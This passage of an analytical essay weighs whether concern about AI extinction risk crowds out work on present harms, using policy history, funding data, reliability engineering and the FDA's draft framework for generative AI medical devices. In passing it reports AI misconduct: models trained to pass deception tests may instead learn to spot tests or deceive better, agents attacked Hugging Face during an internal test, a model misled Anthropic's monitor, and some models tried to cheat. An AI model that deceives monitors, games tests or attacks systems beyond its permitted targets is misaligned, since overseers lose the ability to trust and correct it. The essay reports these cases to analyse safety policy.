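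AI may compete for attention mainly with subjects other than AI. A Chapman University survey found that Americans feared AI's effects on politics and the economy more than climate change, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). This result would fit the worry of Richards and colleagues better than the distraction claim, though a ranking of fears does not show that one fear has displaced another.

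### Searches and grants

Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 comparison of searches and funding before and after extinction risk became a popular subject that spring. Its author worked in AI governance, was closer to the people who fear extinction, and considered each kind of evidence weak on its own.

The comparison covered Google searches for 14 topics, including algorithmic bias, copyright, and well-known critics and campaign groups. Searches for 11 of them increased after the surge of interest in extinction. This proves little, because ChatGPT had made people more curious about AI in general. In a statistical model meant to account for that general interest, the effect of extinction searches was not distinguishable from zero for 10 of the topics.

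In the other four cases, the effects were mixed. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually vary), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 and those about AI ethics by 0.1. Searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4 and those for the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation, by 0.3. Newspapers often quote critics in stories about extinction, which may explain why searches for the critics rose. These estimates depend on the assumption that no other event affected both kinds of search, so a news story that mentioned both extinction and Bender could have produced the same pattern.

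Grants are a more direct measure of the resources that critics are worried about. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, but did not say over how many years. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so money could still have shifted towards catastrophic risk later.

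The Algorithmic Justice League, however, campaigns mainly against bias, so its income doesn't measure spending on AI safety in hospitals or cars. There seems to be no current data series comparing that spending with spending on catastrophic-risk research, and one would be difficult to compile. Carmakers don't usually separate the testing of driving software from other development costs, hospitals check their AI programs as part of ordinary work, and AI companies rarely say how much they spend on safety.

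The sums in dispute are small compared with the industry's spending. Bloomberg reported in March that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion, more than 3,000 times what the ten philanthropies had promised. If either kind of safety work is short of money, the other is a poor source of it.

### Summits, institutes and laws

The clearest case of extinction crowding out other subjects is the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and one dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments could handle present harms better. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable because climate summits also concentrate on global warming and leave local air pollution to others.

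American policy at the time addressed both present harms and future risks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and it also addressed bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In California in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against faked images and other present harms, but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Politicians do not appear to have neglected present harms for future ones in either case.

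By 2025 many governments had lost interest in extinction risk, which allows a rough test of the claim that attention to it distracts from present harms. Brookings observed that policymakers had moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit that February, and welcomed the change because resources were increasingly limited. If attention to extinction had been holding back action on present harms, rules on those harms should then have become stronger.

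In 2025, governments weakened or proposed delaying several protections against existing AI harms. In January, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, including its measures on bias and fraud. In June, NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order to reduce the burden on developers of automated vehicles. In November, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, by a year or more.

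Concern about cost and international competition explains the setbacks of 2025 better than either side's campaigning does. The Commission's reasons for delay were that technical standards were late and that businesses needed simpler rules, and Newsom had also mentioned competition when he vetoed the catastrophic-risk bill. A critic could point out that the AI Act's duties on the most powerful general-purpose models had started on schedule in August 2025, so the European Union was acting on catastrophic risk first. But people worried about extinction had not asked for the rules affecting hospitals to be delayed.

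Britain provides better evidence of a trade-off. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. An organisation that studies severe risks had dropped a present harm from its work. But the institute also gained a team to study the criminal use of AI, including fraud and child abuse images, so part of its work moved from some present harms to others.

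American legislators have often taken up both concerns. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. The ban would have threatened state rules on both present and catastrophic harms, so campaigners on each side had a reason to oppose it. In September Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control, and a month later they introduced another to keep AI companions away from children.

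The policy record is evidence against a general trade-off between attention to present and future harms. It provides little evidence about the narrower trade-off involving life-or-death systems, because none of these bills was mainly about AI in hospitals or cars.

### The reverse claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, has complained that "modern small issues that obviously wouldn't kill everyone" derailed efforts to prevent extinction. Others who share his fear add that focusing on a present fault encourages people to fix it and keep building, and that such fixes take money and talent from research on controlling more powerful systems. Some also say that disputes over bias made "safety" an unwelcome word in the Trump administration.

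The three questions that Swoboda and colleagues asked also apply to this claim. Public opinion gives it little support, since a large majority of Americans still worried about human survival after years of news about bias and lost jobs. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi could test it more directly, because one group read only headlines about present harms. Their article gives no estimate of how much those headlines changed fear of extinction, but they have made the data public.

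Trippenbach and colleagues expect the opposite of what Yudkowsky describes. They think campaigns about jobs and children will make AI a more important political issue and so create support for rules against catastrophe. Their message test does not show that this happens. Voters who worry about jobs might be satisfied with a law on redundancy pay and stop pressing for further rules.

The complaint about the word "safety" has some support. A few months after Britain renamed its institute, the American government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names may reflect political embarrassment about safety, but both bodies continued to study dangerous abilities in advanced models.

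Newsom's veto is stronger evidence, because he gave other risks as a reason for rejecting a bill on catastrophe. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he argued that the bill's focus on the largest models overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could be equally disruptive. He also cited the burden on California's companies, so he might have vetoed the bill anyway. A year later he signed a narrower law requiring large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, and within two weeks another on companion chatbots.

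Both claims are most plausible when one organisation divides a fixed amount of time or money, as the hosts at Bletchley Park did with the summit's programme. A foundation with a set sum for AI may have to choose between testing sepsis alerts and studying deceptive models. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some such trade-offs exist. But Britain's AI Security Institute and the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, are funded by different governments, so closing the institute would not pay for more crash investigators at NHTSA.

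## Whether fixing today's failures also reduces larger risks

If the same work reduced both kinds of risk, it would matter much less which one came first. Regulators and engineers already know how to investigate failures, restrict where a machine may operate and take a bad product off the market. In principle they could apply these methods to any AI system. But they developed them for machines whose worst accidents did not threaten human survival, so people could study what had happened.

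### Learning from crashes

Cummings flew the A-4, in which the pilot's stick moved the control surfaces directly, before she flew the computer-controlled F-18. She told Physics Today that nobody in aviation had previously put a lot of software into a life-or-death system. Pilots were sometimes unsure whether they or the computer had control, and some airliners flew into mountains or hit other aircraft.

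Accidents worldwide have fallen on average since the 1970s, but they rose temporarily in the 1980s and 1990s, which Cummings associates with the new software. These figures are total accidents, not accidents per flight, and airlines fly far more than they did in the 1970s. Flying has therefore become safer by more than the totals suggest, but extra flights could also explain part of the temporary rise. If Cummings is right, software at first made flying more dangerous, and the industry recovered by learning from crashes. She says a lot of people had to die before the industry learned those lessons.

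In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, killing or seriously injuring them. Its makers had replaced protective hardware with software that contained errors. The case became a common lesson for programmers and helped bring about international standards for medical software.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025) that AI should follow the example of aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity, which all build in backups, monitor their systems continuously, and revise their rules as evidence accumulates. She wants compulsory tests of how AI in life-or-death systems copes with deliberate attacks, independent bodies that audit models and repeat developers' experiments, and a confidential database of near misses like aviation's. Lawmakers could adopt these measures without first agreeing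 on the probability of extinction.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), by Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar, reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested a practical remedy. This shows that AI safety was already largely an engineering subject, but it doesn't show that the remedies would work on a much more powerful system. The review stops at November 2023 and leaves out work that wasn't peer-reviewed, including many reports from AI companies and non-profits.

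Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that today's fixes will not work on a superintelligence. She replies that safety engineering has always advanced in steps, and that early aircraft inspections grew into the current strict rules over decades of learning from failures. That is true of aircraft, but her argument applies to a superintelligence only if people survive each failure and have time to learn from it.

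### Hidden failures and missing warnings

In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer examines whether fixing today's failures also reduces larger risks. The essay comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for warning that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, but the views are the engineer's own. It distinguishes *evident* failures, which operators notice in normal use, from *hidden* ones, which they discover only when they need the failed part. Drivers soon notice a flat tyre, but may not learn that the spare is flat until they need it. Likewise, a refinery can run for years with a stuck emergency valve and then be unable to cut off the fuel to a burning furnace.

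The engineer's main fear is that training can turn evident failures into hidden ones. Unlike a faulty brake, a model can learn to pass an inspection without being fixed. Suppose developers test whether a model deceives them, then train it to pass the test. The training equally rewards becoming honest, recognising the test and deceiving more skilfully, so the developers see the same improvement in each case.

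Models are getting better at detecting tests, which makes such failures harder to find, but some testing is still useful. Developers can keep some tests out of training, or check a model's behaviour in ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of a test. They would need to do both anyway for a medical chatbot trained on published exam questions.

Near misses offer a partial answer to the problem of accidents that nobody survives. The agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody, and investigators could study what they had done. How much warning such incidents give depends on how often they become disasters. If each incident has an independent chance *d* of turning into a catastrophe, the average number of harmless incidents before the first catastrophe is

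(1 − *d*) ÷ *d*.

If *d* is one in 1,000, there will be 999 warnings on average before the catastrophe. If *d* is one half, there will be only one on average, and half the time the first incident will be the catastrophe. More capable models probably make *d* larger, because they can do more damage each time they escape. This is a strong reason to investigate incidents thoroughly now, while they are still mostly harmless, and also a reason not to expect the same method to work indefinitely.

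People can also miss the significance of a warning, as OpenAI's leaders did before the attack. A near-miss database would have helped other teams and companies learn what one team had seen, but someone would still have needed the authority to stop the tests.

### The risk matrix

Reliability engineers consider failures that haven't happened yet as well as those that have. They place each danger on a *risk matrix*, a grid of likelihood against severity, and look for the worst credible scenario. According to the engineer's essay for MIRI, a well-run refinery routinely accepts, from any single source, at most roughly a one in 10,000 chance per year that one person will die. As in Price's argument, the limit is stricter for accidents that could kill more people.

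The engineer puts extinction on the same grid, using the median estimate from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which was 5 or 10 per cent depending on how the question was worded. The nearest precedent comes from the Manhattan Project, when some physicists feared a nuclear bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, decided he would leave if the chance was above three in a million. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the AI risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a huge investment in alignment research by another factor of 10. If the risk starts at 5 per cent, the most optimistic combination of these guesses leaves 50 in a million, about 17 times Compton's limit.

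These reductions are guesses, and the survey has the same weakness as other forecasts of extinction, whereas Compton's colleagues understood the physics well enough to calculate the risk. Still, the essay shows that safety engineering does not automatically favour documented failures. An engineer using a risk matrix may deal with an unlikely explosion before a valve that regularly scalds people, and most refinery managers would consider this normal.

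### More reliable, and also more capable

Fixing today's failures could increase extinction risk, because a more reliable system can do more. Suppose an agent must complete 100 steps in a row, cannot recover from a mistake, and has the same independent chance of success at each step. Raising that chance from 99% to 99.9% would raise its chance of completing all 100 steps from about 37% to about 90%.

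| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

If any failed step ends a 100-step job, raising an agent's success rate on each step from 95 to 99 per cent makes it about 60 times as likely to finish. The same improvement would help an agent process hospital referrals or break into a hospital's network. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller, but greater reliability still makes both jobs more likely to succeed.

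Whether fixing today's failures also reduces larger risks depends on which kind of reliability improves. An agent becomes safer on any task if it stays within its permissions more reliably, but finishing tasks more reliably makes it safer only if the tasks are well chosen. OpenAI listed persistence with impossible tasks among the causes of the Hugging Face attack, although customers usually want agents to be persistent.

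Tests labelled as safety tests don't always measure safety separately from general capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability, and found that more capable models scored higher on many of the benchmarks. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. It would also have little reason to spend its safety budget on raising those scores, since they would rise anyway as it built stronger models.

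Other results suggest that reliability and honesty do not always improve as models become more capable. Rabanser and colleagues found that the reliability of agents had improved far less than their accuracy, and AISI found no consistent link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat. Work on these weaknesses is more likely to both prevent today's failures and reduce larger risks, because a hospital and an AI laboratory both need an agent that reports when it cannot finish a task.

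### How small failures could add up

Present failures might also contribute directly to a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken political and economic institutions until they collapse under a shock they would once have survived. On this view, someone who works on present harms may already be working on existential risk.

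*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that AI could be an existential risk factor without ever becoming generally intelligent. In the paper's sense, a risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, without itself destroying humanity's prospects. The usual example is a war between great powers, which most of humanity could survive but which might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. A race between countries to lead in AI could add to such dangers by discouraging cooperation, tempting developers to neglect safety and making armed conflict more likely.

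Even a small increase in the risk of war could outweigh the deaths that AI causes directly. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear war in the next decade is 1 per cent, that unreliable military AI raises it to 1.1 per cent, and that such a war would kill a billion people. The increase would add a million expected deaths, 100 times as many as a danger that kills 1,000 people a year for a decade. The false report about a Chinese ship's nuclear cargo shows that an AI error can bring armed forces closer to a confrontation, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

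However, the argument covers only some present failures. A missed case of sepsis or a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance doesn't obviously make war more likely. Many of the routes to larger risks that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe don't involve failure. For example, they worry about governments using AI to watch their citizens, which more accurate facial recognition would make easier. They describe plausible connections but don't measure them, and they deliberately leave out the ways AI might help people deal with other catastrophes. Their paper therefore can't show whether AI raises or lowers the total risk.

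In February 2026, the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge warned in the Guardian of a Hindenburg-style AI disaster. The German airship *Hindenburg* caught fire in 1937, killing 36 people, and public confidence in passenger airships never recovered. An AI disaster of that kind would be far less severe than extinction, and it might even make extinction less likely if governments responded by restricting the most powerful systems.

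But people don't always react to an accident in proportion to the danger. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which killed nobody at the time, American regulators didn't approve construction of another new reactor until 2012. If a fatal chatbot error led to a similar freeze on medical AI, patients could lose tools that work, such as the Swedish breast screening program, while AI companies continued more dangerous research in private. Preventing ordinary failures would make such a reaction less likely, so people who fear extinction also have a reason to care about those failures.

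### New rules for generative AI in medicine

American regulators are now working out what safety engineering would mean for language models in medicine. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use AI to generate text, images or other content. FDA (2026) linked the effort to the Trump administration's aim of getting AI medical products to market faster. According to the agency's web page, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

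The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices would rate each function of a device on a grid much like a refinery's risk matrix. One axis is how independently the device acts, from giving information to acting without supervision, and the other is how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the agency's examples. Suggesting a cream for poison ivy rates low, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital rates high, even though both only give information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating.

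A maker would then test its device roughly as a medical school tests a student. The first stage would cover ten areas, including whether the device recognises emergencies, admits uncertainty and gives consistent answers to reworded questions. More realistic trials would follow, such as conversations with actors or a *shadow deployment*, in which the device works on real cases but staff don't see its output. Makers of riskier devices would need more evidence. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require, and that formal guidance could be years away.

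The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, has lobbied for this since 2024. It argues that a study before release examines one version of a model on one group of patients, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Its clients would also save money. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the agency has suggested similar exchanges before but been reluctant to make them.

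Suppose a device gives 100,000 answers a week, of which one in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, and doctors check a random 1 per cent. The device will give ten dangerous answers a week, but the doctors will see one only every ten weeks on average. By then, about 100 patients will have received dangerous advice. A regulator might accept that delay if most of the patients would see a doctor before acting on the advice and the device did a lot of good in the meantime. It could not accept waiting for a failure to happen if the first one might kill millions of people.

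### Who should answer for failures

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups say the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. MedTech Dive reports that hospitals and medical groups have also said manufacturers should monitor AI devices after release.

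Healthcare providers have an obvious interest in this answer, but it is largely right about who has the information. A doctor who gets one wrong result from a tool can't tell whether it was a rare error or the result of a recent software update. Providers still bear some of the responsibility, because hospitals decide which patients to use a tool on, where to set its alerts and how much time staff have to check its advice.

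"Technology companies" also covers both device makers and the developers of *foundation models*, which are large general-purpose models from companies such as OpenAI or Google. Many device makers will build on a foundation model, and its developer may change it without asking them. Under the FDA's approach, the device maker would have to show that the finished product was safe. The foundation model's developer could give the agency a confidential file on the model, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the device maker would still be responsible.

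A device maker that is responsible for another company's model has good reason to demand warning of changes. The FDA has asked whether contracts and technical controls could help makers detect and respond to updates. If hospitals refused to buy devices without a guarantee of such warning, the leading AI companies would have a commercial reason to document their models better, whatever they thought about extinction risk. But medicine may be too small a part of their business to give device makers much bargaining power.

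The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) focuses on the framework's grid. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and foundation model companies, warns that sharp boundaries between categories would tempt manufacturers to design around the boundaries instead of the risk. It also wants the agency to test specific tasks and avoid broad claims of "competency". That seems sensible given the experiments in which chatbots did well on medical exams but badly when the public used them. Task-by-task tests are less useful for finding what a model might do outside its task, which is the main concern with the most advanced systems.

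### Which measures would reach frontier models

Several of the FDA's ideas would also be useful for *frontier models*, the most advanced general-purpose systems, though the agency did not design any of them to prevent a catastrophe.

| Measure | Use in a medical device | Use for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of whether the system stays within its task | Checks that users can't manipulate it into giving advice outside its purpose | Checks that an agent doesn't attack systems outside its permitted targets |
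| Human approval before irreversible actions | Stops a wrong order before it reaches a patient | Stops an agent before it publishes software or deletes records |
| Shadow deployment | Shows how it handles real patients without affecting their care | Gives the model fewer clues that it is in a test |
| Monitoring after release | Finds errors that earlier tests missed | Finds misuse and rule-breaking in public products, but not in a company's own laboratory |
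| File on the foundation model | Tells the regulator about training data, known failures and updates | Covers the same models, but is voluntary and concentrates on healthcare |

Human approval is probably the most valuable of these for both purposes, provided the person has time to think. Shadow deployment would be harder to use with agents than with a program that reads scans, because an agent that sends a command and gets no real response may soon detect that its actions have no effect.

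The FDA has also asked whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring. This would make it affordable to check far more than 1 per cent of a device's answers, but a model can mislead the monitor that checks it, as Mythos 5 misled Anthropic's monitor. A medical monitor could make the same mistake if it relied on a device's confident explanation of a wrong dose, so making monitors more independent of the models they check would help in both cases.

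The biggest gap is that medical device rules apply too late. The FDA regulates finished devices, and Covington notes that the agency has not settled which generative AI functions count as devices. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test, before there was any product for a regulator to approve, monitor or recall. Rules for the most dangerous models would have to cover how companies train and test them, including who may connect a test to the internet and who can stop it. Road safety is a closer model than medicine, since California requires a permit before a company may test a driverless car on public roads.
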